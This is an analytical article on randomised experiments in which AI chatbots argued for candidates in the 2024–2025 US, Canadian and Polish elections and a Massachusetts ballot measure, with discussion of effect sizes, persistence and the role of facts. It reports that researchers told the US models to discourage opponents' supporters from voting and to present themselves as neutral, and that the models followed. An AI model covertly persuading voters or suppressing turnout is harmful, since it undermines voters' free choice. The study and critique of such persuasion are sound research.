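# AI dialogue experiments on voters in the US, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024–2025

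## How the experiments were run and how far opinions moved

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a political candidate and answer objections as they arise. In 2024 and 2025, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and three co-authors tested how such arguments affect voters. People in the United States, Canada and Poland chatted for a few minutes with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming national election, and the researchers recorded each person's preference before and after. The candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the United States, the Liberal Mark Carney and the Conservative Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski and the right-wing Karol Nawrocki in Poland. A fourth, smaller experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure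 on psychedelic drugs. Nature published the paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, on 4 December 2025.

Earlier research gave reasons to expect either a large effect or almost none. Studies of election advertising mostly find that it changes few minds, which political scientists call "minimal effects", and most voters already hold firm views of presidential candidates. But a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can respond to the reason a voter has just given. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published exchange between the research team and the paper's referees, Rand pointed to earlier findings that talks with canvassers had large and lasting effects on prejudice and that dialogues with AI durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories. Neither finding concerned a choice between presidential candidates. One referee cautioned that people may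 discount what a chatbot tells them because its factual errors are so well publicised.

### The US procedure

The US experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024. The team recruited participants through the online survey platforms Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, and 2,306 people finished: 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Participants first gave a candidate preference score from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump). They also rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 and said whom they would choose if the election were that day. The options included third parties and not voting.

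Participants were then randomly assigned a candidate for the AI to argue for and a conversation about either policy or character. Those in the policy half picked the issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, such as the economy or immigration. The others picked a personal trait, such as integrity or competence, also from a list of 19. Everyone wrote a few lines about why their choice mattered and how they thought Harris and Trump differed on it. These lines were put into the AI's prompt, the text a model is given to respond to, as if they were the participant's opening message.

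The rest of the prompt gave the model the participant's intended vote, preference score, likelihood of voting and chosen topic. The team told the model to move the participant towards its assigned candidate, whatever the participant's prior views, and to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. The model was also to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based, to use analogies and metaphors, and to begin by gently acknowledging the participant's views. In the later experiments, the team called these instructions, without the order to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, the baseline condition.

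To keep the replies current, the researchers combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with Perplexity's search-based models in a three-part system. The first part decided whether a reply needed a web search, the second ran the search, and the third wrote the reply. The conversation lasted three rounds and about eight minutes. Participants typed about 32 words in the first round and slightly fewer in each round after that. In one exchange that Lin and colleagues reproduce, a voter complained that Democrats were lenient on immigration. The pro-Harris AI acknowledged that the worry was common, called the idea that Harris supports open borders a misconception, and described her plans for border technology and legal routes of entry.

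Participants then answered the questions about preference, turnout and vote choice again. Of the 2,457 people who had completed the first set of questions, 151 dropped out before the end, and the team found no sign that either AI caused more people to drop out than the other.

The sources are hard to reconcile on what participants knew about the AI. According to Lin and colleagues, the team told participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", but did not name the model. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release, participants were aware the AI would try to persuade them. In the debriefing afterwards, the researchers disclosed that the models had instructions to persuade participants and to change their interest in voting, which would have had little point if participants already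 knew. The press release may mean only that the AI's allegiance became obvious once it began to argue. This affects what a campaign can learn from the results, since a voter who believes she is talking to a neutral party may give way more easily than one who knows she is hearing an advocate.

The debriefing, which took place before election day, also warned participants not to treat the AI's messages as impartial advice and referred them to official election websites and non-partisan fact-checkers. Rand said the team wanted to avoid affecting real votes, which is also why every outcome in the study is self-reported.

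### The other experiments and their comparison groups

The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and the Polish one 2,118, and both ran before the 2025 elections. The procedure was much the same as in the US, but everyone discussed a policy issue, because policy conversations had worked better there, and the prompt no longer told the AI to discourage opponents from voting. The team randomly assigned Canadians to talk to a GPT model, DeepSeek or Meta's Llama, and Poles to talk to GPT or DeepSeek. The models did not differ significantly in how far they moved people in either country. For about half of the Canadians and three quarters of the Poles, the AI had altered instructions, for instance to avoid facts or to avoid tailoring the message. The Canadian and Polish effects reported below are from the baseline condition, which covered 766 Canadians and 523 Poles.

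Every participant in the three election experiments talked to an AI that argued for one side or the other. Only the ballot study, with 501 participants, had a neutral control chat, in which the AI tried to persuade people that cats are better than dogs.

This absence of a control group shapes how one can count a change of opinion, and the paper uses two measures. The gap between arms is the difference in outcome between people who talked to the AI for one candidate and people who talked to the AI for the other, adjusted for their earlier answers. Leaving out some further terms, the team estimated it from an equation of the form

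score after = *a* + *b* × arm + *c* × score before

in which "arm" is 0 for one AI and 1 for the other, so that *b* is the gap. Because chance decided who met which AI, anything that acts on both groups alike, such as the day's news or the mere fact of answering twice, drops out of *b*.

The before-to-after shift is the change in the same people's answers from before the chat to after it. It shows what happened on each side separately, but without a comparison group. For example, Carney supporters who had rated their likelihood of voting at the maximum of 100 averaged 1.2 points lower after talking to an AI that urged them to vote. This doesn't show that the AI put them off, because people who start at the top of a scale can only stay there or come down. Lin and colleagues explain a similar fall in Poland the same way.

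On the Canadian preference scores, the pro-Carney AI moved its participants 4.6 points towards Carney, and the pro-Poilievre AI moved its participants 5.2 points towards Poilievre. The two groups began about level, so they ended almost 10 points apart. The estimated gap is 10.0, slightly more than the 9.7 sum of the unrounded shifts, because the estimate adjusts for participants' earlier answers. A 10-point gap between the groups therefore corresponds to an average movement of about 5 points per person.

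### Effects on preference and stated vote

The table shows the gap between arms in each election, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Preference is in points on the 0–100 scale, and stated vote is in percentage points.

| Election | Preference (scale points) | Stated vote for the left or centre candidate (percentage points) | Stated vote for the right-wing candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
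| US | 2.9 [2.0, 3.7] | Harris 3.1 [1.7, 4.4] | Trump 2.2 [1.0, 3.4] |
| Canada | 10.0 [7.5, 12.6] | Carney 8.4 [5.1, 11.8] | Poilievre 9.8 [6.7, 12.9] |
| Poland | 9.9 [6.7, 13.2] | Trzaskowski 9.5 [4.5, 14.4] | Nawrocki 6.3 [2.2, 10.3] |

All nine intervals exclude zero. The Polish votes are for the first round, which had more than two candidates. When the team asked about a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, the gaps were larger, at 11.4 and 13.3 percentage points. Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, had worried that a scale that sets one candidate against the other might exaggerate the effect. The vote question also offered other candidates and abstention, and the effects were about the same size, which eases that concern somewhat.

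The US figure of 2.9 points averages two kinds of conversation. The regression coefficients imply a gap of about 3.8 points for conversations about a policy issue and about 1.9 for those about a candidate's character. The difference between the two is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

Most of the movement came from opposing voters, the participants who initially preferred the candidate the AI argued against. This is partly arithmetic, since a Harris supporter already at 0 on the scale cannot move further towards Harris. For the US, press accounts put the larger of the two opposing-voter shifts at 3.9 points or "almost 4", but they disagree about which candidate's supporters moved that far. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the larger shift as towards Trump and a smaller one of 2.3 points towards Harris. The paper's statistics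 suggest the reverse. In the main US regression, the gap between arms widens as participants' initial preference moves towards Trump, so Trump supporters were more movable. Most of their movement must have been towards Harris, because an AI that agreed with participants strengthened their views only slightly. Rand also told the referees that the pro-Trump AI was, if anything, the less effective of the two. The 3.9 points are therefore best read as the shift of Trump supporters towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris AI. The size of the smaller shift, among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI, remains uncertain, with some reports giving 1.5 points and others a little over 2.

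Much of the press coverage gave a figure of 10 points, which does not always mean the same thing. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) wrote that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more "in many cases", a statement that also covers a companion paper in Science. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. Neither figure can be the preference gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 in the table, because those include all participants and add together two movements in opposite directions.

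The figure does hold up, however, for opposing voters in those two countries. Rand told the referees that roughly 10% of the people who had initially favoured someone else switched their stated vote to the AI's candidate. A shift of similar size in preference is also plausible. Poilievre supporters made up 39% of the Canadian sample, so if Carney supporters had not moved, the average shift of 4.6 points towards Carney would require a shift of almost 12 points among Poilievre supporters. Any movement towards Carney among his own supporters would lower that number. None of the US presidential results comes near 10 points. Rand described them in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* as "a couple of percentage points".

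### The ballot measure

The largest effects were on Question 4, a November 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised and regulated certain psychedelic substances. Few people had heard much campaigning about it. The researchers asked participants to rate their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes) and divided them into three groups by their answers.

Strong opponents, who had answered below 20, talked either to an AI arguing for a yes vote or to the one arguing for cats. The first group ended up 14.8 points more favourable than the second (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters, who had answered above 80, talked either to an AI arguing for a no vote or to the cat advocate, and the argument for no lowered their support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). Participants in between had no control chat. Half heard the case for yes and half the case for no, and the two halves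 finished 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5). Like the Canadian 10.0, this is a gap between two persuaded groups, so it is not directly comparable with the other two results and does not show that the undecided moved furthest. If the two AIs were equally persuasive, each moved support by about 11 points.

There were only 99 strong opponents, so their interval is wide. Still, the comparison with a neutral chat makes this the clearest evidence in the paper that the argument itself moved people, and that talking to a friendly chatbot for a few minutes does not do so on its own. Attitudes to legalising psychedelics in general moved by similar amounts, but attitudes to legalising cannabis did not change significantly in any group.

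### Turnout

The researchers instructed the US models to discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting. The prompt suggested arguing that a single vote will not change the outcome, that abstention can be a form of protest, and that an ill-informed or conflicted person may do better to stay at home. The models used these arguments. In one reproduced message, the pro-Trump AI told a voter concerned about the Supreme Court that it would explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome".

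These arguments had no measurable effect. Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 0.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump AI, and Trump supporters rated theirs 0.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI. Neither change was statistically significant, and both confidence intervals include a drop of less than one point. Encouragement worked better. Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points after a chat with the pro-Trump AI, and Harris supporters' rose by 2.4 points after a chat with the pro-Harris AI. The gaps between arms were 2.2 points for Trump supporters and 2.1 for Harris supporters. More than half of the participants had rated their likelihood at 100 before the chat, so their ratings could not rise. Among the rest, the gaps were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

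In the US, preference moved mainly among opposing voters, yet stated votes for the AI's candidate rose about as much among that candidate's supporters as among opponents. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI won votes among opponents by persuading them and among supporters by making them more willing to turn out.

The effect on turnout mostly did not replicate in Canada and Poland. In Canada, neither AI produced a significant gap in likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski AI produced a significant gap of 4.4 points, but the pro-Nawrocki AI did not produce one.

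### Why the US effect was smaller

The researchers' leading explanation for the difference between 2.9 points and 10 is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts could add little. The ballot measure result fits this explanation. American participants moved further on that less familiar question than Canadians or Poles did on any candidate, which shows at least that the Americans were not unusually resistant to a chatbot.

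The team offers two other possible explanations. One is that a two-party contest leaves less room for movement than a race with several parties. The other, raised by Nai and Vargiu, is that the US model argued for a candidate and against voting in the same conversation, and this mixed message might have undermined itself. Rand conceded that instructing the model to do both, which the team had expected to make it as effective as possible, may have been counterproductive. The weaker conversations about character explain only a small part of the difference, because policy conversations alone still produced a US gap of less than 4 points.

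None of these explanations has been tested. The country, candidates, party system, AI models and turnout instruction all changed between the US and Canadian experiments, and no experiment in the paper varied how much participants already knew about a candidate.

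## How the effects compare with campaign advertising and what they could mean for votes

Most accounts of the US experiment compare its effect with that of television advertising. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after discussing policy with the pro-Harris AI, about four times the effect of an advertisement. In the New York Times, Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) wrote more broadly that a short chat with a trained chatbot was about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. The fourfold figure implies that an advertisement moves people by about one point, so the 1.51 points that AIhub gives for likely Harris voters is only about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement.

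### The advertising benchmark

The evidence on 2016 comes from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed presidential campaign advertisements to a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans from the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to watch either campaign advertising or only a placebo advertisement for car insurance. In total, they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people and 49 campaign advertisements, about half of which attacked Trump.

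On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a favourability scale from 1 to 5, in the direction its makers wanted. This equals about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stated votes moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Coppock and colleagues looked for kinds of voter or advertisement with much larger effects and found little sign of any. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise. The later *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the paper, none of them in these two averages.

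Political Science Now's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* describes a larger body of evidence, an archive of 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. These advertisements also differed only a little in how well they persuaded. Even small effects per person can add up over a great deal of advertising and matter in a close race, according to research cited by Hewitt (2024).

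In all these experiments, people watched the advertisement as part of a survey. Field experiments, which test campaigning on voters in their everyday lives, have found less persuasion. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing and other kinds of contact in 2018, and estimated that the average effect on choice of candidate in general elections was close to zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) summarise that work as showing that persuasion early in a campaign wears off before election day, and that attempts close to election day reliably fail.

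### Comparing like with like

An advertising experiment measures the effect of one side's message by comparing people who saw it with people who saw a neutral message. The gap between the two arms of a dialogue experiment combines the effects of both sides' messages, so half the gap is comparable to the effect of an advertisement. The table compares the US results with the 2016 averages. Preference is in points on a 0–100 scale, stated vote is in percentage points, and the ratios are calculated from unrounded figures.

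| US outcome | Chatbot | Advertisement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: likely Trump voters, policy chats with the pro-Harris AI | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Preference: all participants, full gap between arms | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Preference: all participants, half the gap | 1.45 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Stated vote for Harris: all participants, half the gap | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Stated vote for Trump: all participants, half the gap | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

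The ratio of about four therefore depends on comparing the more responsive group of opposing voters, in the more effective kind of conversation, with the average for everyone who saw an advertisement. When all voters are included on both sides of the comparison, a chatbot's effect was between slightly larger than an advertisement's and about twice as large. Even that range is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the advertising effect on votes runs from just below zero to about 2 percentage points. The true ratio could be well above or below the ones in the table.

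The outcome measures are not exactly the same either. The favourability scale rates one candidate, while the preference score compares two, so a participant's preference score can change because they like one candidate more or the other less. The time involved also differs, since a television advertisement typically lasts 30 seconds and the US conversations lasted about eight minutes. Sixteen advertisements in a row would probably not have sixteen times the effect of one, but campaigns should still consider the difference in length because they have to compete for voters' attention.

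The researchers have described the comparison in different ways. An anonymous referee wanted them to soften the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". In a draft passage that Rand quoted to the referees, the team conceded that its effects were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the US. After publication, Rand told Scientific American that the US effect was not huge but was "substantially bigger" than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Both descriptions are consistent with the table, depending on the row.

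In Canada and Poland, half the gap was about 5 points for all participants, about four times the American advertising figure. But this ratio compares Canadian and Polish voters with American ones, and an advertisement for Carney or Nawrocki might also have moved people further than one for Clinton or Trump.

### AI against human persuaders

Campaigns also persuade through conversations between voters and volunteers or paid canvassers, and comparing AI with human persuaders is a fairer test than comparing it with advertising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it. A control group chatted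 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 8.2 points more than they did. To find more persuasive people, the team held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The AI beat this group by 5.6 points. The team also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare and to win. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI beat them by 4.6 (interval 3.1 to 6.1).

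Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed their deficit to 4.1 points. They had averaged 54 words a message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

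For a campaign that already has volunteers texting voters, this is a strong reason to expect more from an AI than from the volunteers, but it is weaker evidence about canvassing in general. Everyone in these experiments had to type, which suits a language model and removes any advantage a canvasser gets from being heard or seen in person. The political conversations were also about policies, and people may be easier to persuade about policies than about a choice between two candidates.

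### How much of the effect lasts

An effect that fades within days is of little use to a campaign unless it comes just before the vote. The team resurveyed the US participants between 4 October and 2 November 2024, and 1,936 of them (84%) answered, on average 41 days after their conversation.

The main analysis relates each person's change at the follow-up to the same person's change immediately after the chat:

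score at follow-up − score before = *a* + *b* × (score after − score before) + *c* × score before

Here *b* is the persistence slope, which would be 1 if everyone kept all of their immediate change and 0 if later answers were unrelated to it. For candidate preference, Lin and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), hence the common statement that a third of the effect lasted more than a month. On the pessimistic assumption that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, the slope was 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33). For stated votes, the slopes were higher, at 0.50 for Harris and 0.63 for Trump.

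A more direct test is to compare the two arms again at the follow-up, as the team had done straight after the chat. For candidate preference, the remaining gap was about 26% of the original one, or roughly three quarters of a point, and was not statistically significant. For stated votes, the gap was 2.97 percentage points for Harris, nearly as large as on the first day, but only 0.04 points for Trump. There is no obvious reason why only one effect would last, and both intervals are about 5 percentage points wide, so the difference is most likely due to chance.

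Lin and colleagues argue that the direct comparison had too little statistical power because the effect had shrunk and fewer people took part. To support this, they simulated experiments under 400 combinations of assumptions about sample size, effect size and decay. The slope was statistically significant in 85% of them, and the direct comparison in only 41%. A non-significant gap at the follow-up therefore doesn't prove that the effect had disappeared.

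However, the simulations do not settle whether the slope measures persuasion. Each one included a real AI effect that partly lasted, so they show how well the method detects persistence when it exists. In the real data, the slope is a correlation, as the team acknowledges, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much each participant changed their mind. People's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. Suppose a participant whose real position is 60 carelessly answers 50 before the chat, then 60 after it and 60 again in October. Her answers would show a lasting 10-point shift, although nothing persuaded her.

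The team argues that outside events had too little time to intervene, since only about eight minutes separated the first two questions, but this does not address careless answers. Including the initial score in the equation only partly corrects for them, because a careless 50 is treated the same as a sincere one. Some positive slope would probably appear even among people who had chatted about an unrelated topic such as cats, and the US experiment had no such group with which to measure it. The 26% from the direct comparison is the better estimate in principle because it rests on random assignment. It is close to the slopes for preference, which makes a lasting effect of a quarter to a third plausible, but the data are also compatible with no lasting effect.

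### From effects per person to votes

What a campaign gains depends on the effect per conversation, the share of it that lasts and the share of voters who have a conversation at all. Here is an illustration, not a forecast. After talking to the pro-Harris AI, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. Suppose that a campaign gets 5% of all voters to have such a conversation, and that half the effect lasts until election day, as the slope of 0.50 for Harris votes would suggest:

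2.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

That is about 50 votes in every 100,000, which could decide an extremely close race but would be too small to notice in most others. The 2.1-point figure is a before-to-after shift with no control group. Using half the gap between arms instead, 1.5 points, would lower the estimate to about 0.04%, or 40 votes in every 100,000.

Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. An advertisement that moves votes by 0.7 percentage points and reaches 15% of voters has the same total effect, before any fading, as the chatbot reaching 5%. Television can reach far more than 15% of voters.

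The 2026 US midterm campaigns give some idea of how many voters AI conversations could realistically reach. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by late October a growing number of campaigns were using language models to text with voters, mostly to learn what they cared about and sometimes to change their minds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the texting company Convos said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and that it had signed up about half of those by July. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

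Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures are consistent if the company counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. The company is describing its own product, so it has little reason to understate them. If each text went to a different voter, a reach of 1% would reduce the 50 votes in the illustration to about 10.

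Those who do reply are unlikely to be representative of voters. Voters who opposed the candidate shifted most in the experiments, but they have the least reason to answer that candidate's texts. Rand told the referees that getting such people to engage would be "a major challenge".

Voters may also resent being approached by a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a campaign's plan to contact them about an issue they considered important. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a human or a chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found contact by a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions than contact by a human. They were also more inclined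 to avoid the campaign in future and trusted the organisation behind it less, but they were not clearly less willing to take part.

These were reactions to a description, and a pleasant conversation might soften them. But campaigns in California and North Dakota must already tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. The researchers, by contrast, had told the US participants that the AI was neutral.

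### Stated votes and real actions

Even voters who reply differ from the experiments' participants, who had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to talk to an AI. In exploratory analyses, Rand and his colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. The effects were smaller among people who were more involved in politics and, less clearly, among older people. Both groups are more likely to vote, so the average effect on participants may overstate the effect on people who turn out.

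Each participant also heard from only one side. As Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, voters in real campaigns hear competing messages from all sides and can ignore any source. If both parties used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out. The side that reached more people or started earlier would have an advantage.

The Nature experiments recorded only stated votes, and people may not do what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that either urged them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or discussed a neutral topic. They counted as having signed only if they went to a separate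 website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. The persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

AI conversations can therefore change behaviour as well as survey answers. But the same experiments give reason for caution about predicting behaviour from attitudes. The first compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and the combinations that changed people's views of the petition most did not produce the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05). The second compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but with so few data points the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

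Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Similarly, in the US election experiment, preferences shifted among opponents and stated turnout rose among supporters. A campaign might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to mobilize its supporters than to persuade its opponents, and supporters are also more likely to reply. However, the turnout result mostly failed to replicate in Canada and Poland, and signing an online petition right after the conversation is much easier than going to vote weeks later.

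The counts of texts and conversations that vendors gave NPR cannot show whether anyone voted differently. A campaign could measure the effect on turnout by randomly choosing which voters on its list receive AI texts and then checking the official records of who voted. Effects on the choice of candidate are harder to measure because the ballot is secret. A campaign could randomise whole precincts and compare their results, but at the effect sizes and reply rates above, it would need a very large number of precincts.

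## Whether factual claims did the persuading

In the abstract of the Nature paper, Lin and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence rather than by using sophisticated psychological techniques. This is surprising because, as Science News pointed out, people rarely change minds by reciting facts. The conclusion combines the claims that the AI used many facts, that conversations with more facts were more persuasive, and that the AI became less persuasive without facts. Only the third claim rests on a randomised comparison.

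### How the AI argued

The team drew up a list of 27 persuasion strategies to describe the conversations. Fifteen came from a 2024 review of strategies that campaigners use and political scientists have studied. The team also asked OpenAI's o1 model how it would approach the task and kept 16 of its 18 suggestions, four of which were already among the fifteen. The strategies range from politeness, storytelling and testimonials to name-calling and stirring up anger. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then rated every conversation separately. They scored each strategy 0 if the AI did not use it, 0.5 if it used it to some extent and 1 if it used it prominently, and the team averaged the two scores.

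By this measure, the AI was mainly polite, factual and responsive to the individual. It relied less on emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote, as Vargiu and Nai note in their commentary. But the ratings are coarse, so a conversation with three statistics and one with twenty could both score 1. The ratings also don't separate facts from reasoning, because the definition of "evidence and facts" includes logical appeals.

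As referees, Nai and Vargiu called the list "a bit like a hodgepodge", partly because it mixes what the AI argued with how it argued. Rand replied that the list was meant to be descriptive and that the team preferred to include too much. The referees' more serious objection was that the team had told the AI to be respectful, fact-based and attentive to the participant's views, so finding that it behaved that way might show only that language models follow instructions.

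The team addressed this by adding a "non-specific" condition to the Polish experiment. It removed all advice on style from the AI's instructions, leaving only which candidate to argue for, what the participant thought and whether to encourage voting. The AI still used many facts and remained polite, and the only substantial difference was that it told fewer stories. Removing the word "subtle" may also have had an effect, since one pro-Nawrocki reply praised a voter for his "89/100 chance of voting", a figure from his survey answers.

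These models therefore seem to argue politics in a factual style by default. The test was imperfect because the stripped-down prompt still called for an "engaging and informative" conversation, but that is a much weaker hint than an instruction to be fact-based.

### Which strategies went with larger shifts

For the US experiment, the team looked for the strategies that best predicted each participant's before-to-after shift. It used 35 predictors: the 27 strategies, the accuracy of the AI's statements, and seven control terms such as the participant's initial preference. An ordinary regression would give every predictor some weight, including those that matter only by chance. The team instead used a lasso regression, which chooses the weights *β* that minimise

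sum of squared prediction errors + *λ* × sum of |*β*|

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so weak predictors drop out of the model. The larger *λ* is, the fewer predictors remain. The team chose *λ* by cross-validation. They fitted the model to nine tenths of the data, checked its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until each tenth had been used for checking.

Providing facts was among the strongest predictors of a shift. Personalisation also predicted larger shifts in the US, while storytelling did not.

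This is still only a correlation, because what the AI says depends partly on the participant. Someone who asks what Harris's tax plan would cost invites a factual answer, and she may also be more willing to change her mind than someone who writes that Harris is a liar. Facts and shifts would then be correlated even if the facts had no effect. The team recognised this problem when it left "address objections" off the list, because the AI can only use that strategy when a participant objects, and people who object are probably harder to persuade. The same reasoning applies to facts, though less strongly.

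### Taking the facts away

The Canadian and Polish experiments provide better evidence, because the AI's instructions were randomly assigned. The Canadian experiment had two conditions, baseline and no-facts. The Polish experiment had those two, the non-specific condition, and a "non-personalised" condition in which the AI was told not to tailor its message.

Leaving out some further terms, the team estimated the effect of the no-facts instructions from the equation

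score after = *a* + *b* × arm + *c* × score before + *d* × no-facts + *e* × arm × no-facts

Here "no-facts" is 1 for people in that condition and 0 for people in the baseline condition. The gap between arms is *b* in the baseline condition, where the last two terms are zero, and *b* + *e* in the no-facts condition. The interaction coefficient *e* is the change in the gap when the AI argues without facts. In Canada, Lin and colleagues estimated *b* at 10.05 and *e* at −5.88, so the no-facts gap was 4.17. In Poland, the estimates were 9.94 and −7.74, so the gap was 2.20. The other Polish gaps are calculated the same way.

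| Condition | Gap between arms (scale points) | Change from baseline [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, baseline | 10.0 | |
| Canada, no-facts | 4.2 | −5.9 [−9.3, −2.5] |
| Poland, baseline | 9.9 | |
| Poland, no-facts | 2.2 | −7.7 [−11.8, −3.7] |
| Poland, non-personalised | 8.4 | −1.6 [−6.0, 2.9] |
| Poland, non-specific | 8.1 | −1.8 [−6.3, 2.7] |

Instructing the AI not to use facts reduced its effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. The other two changes made no significant difference, although their intervals are wide enough to include a loss of more than half the effect. In a direct comparison, which is more informative, the non-personalised AI outperformed the AI told not to use facts by about 6 points (interval roughly 2 to 10, calculated from the published standard errors).

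The before-to-after shifts are consistent with this. All four AIs moved people less without facts, and the pro-Nawrocki AI's average shift fell from 5.2 points to 0.4. Nawrocki's supporters even moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking to it. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the AI, but there was no neutral chat for comparison, so it could also reflect the usual tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people are asked again.

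The evidence is weaker for stated votes. The estimated gap shrank for every candidate in both countries, including in the Polish runoff question, but only the reduction in the gap for Poilievre, from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9, remained significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

### What else the instructions removed

In a baseline reply from the US experiment, the pro-Trump AI told a voter concerned about the courts that Trump had "nominated three Supreme Court justices", named them, and argued that they had made the court more conservative. In a no-facts reply from the Canadian experiment, the pro-Carney AI compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener, but said almost nothing that a voter could check or dispute.

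An anonymous referee thought the no-facts prompt went much too far. The team had forbidden the AI to use specific facts, "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations", or any strategy based on reasons. The referee called this "extremely lobotomizing" and found the prompt confusing even for a human, since it asked the AI to focus on the candidate's qualifications without stating any specific facts about them. The referee suggested that the comparison might really be between concrete and abstract language.

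Rand replied that the prompt was meant to suppress persuasion based on rational argument in general. The team had modelled it on earlier work by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4 failed to talk people out of conspiracy theories when it could not use evidence. Rand also supplied sample replies, including those with the captain and the gardener, to show that the AI still produced coherent arguments. The referee accepted the revision.

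The samples show that the no-facts AI made sense, but not that facts were the only thing it lacked. According to the strategy ratings, it also used counter-arguments and questions that prompt reflection less than the baseline AI did. The team had told the baseline AI to use "compelling arguments" and to address the participant's concerns, but left both instructions out of the no-facts prompt. A voter who asked how Poilievre would bring down rents might therefore have received an answer that contained no facts or reasoning and didn't really address the question. Any of these omissions could have made the AI less convincing.

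The no-facts prompt also differed in including a notice that the AI was part of a research study. This probably did not make the AI less forceful, because the non-personalised prompt included the same notice and the AI remained persuasive.

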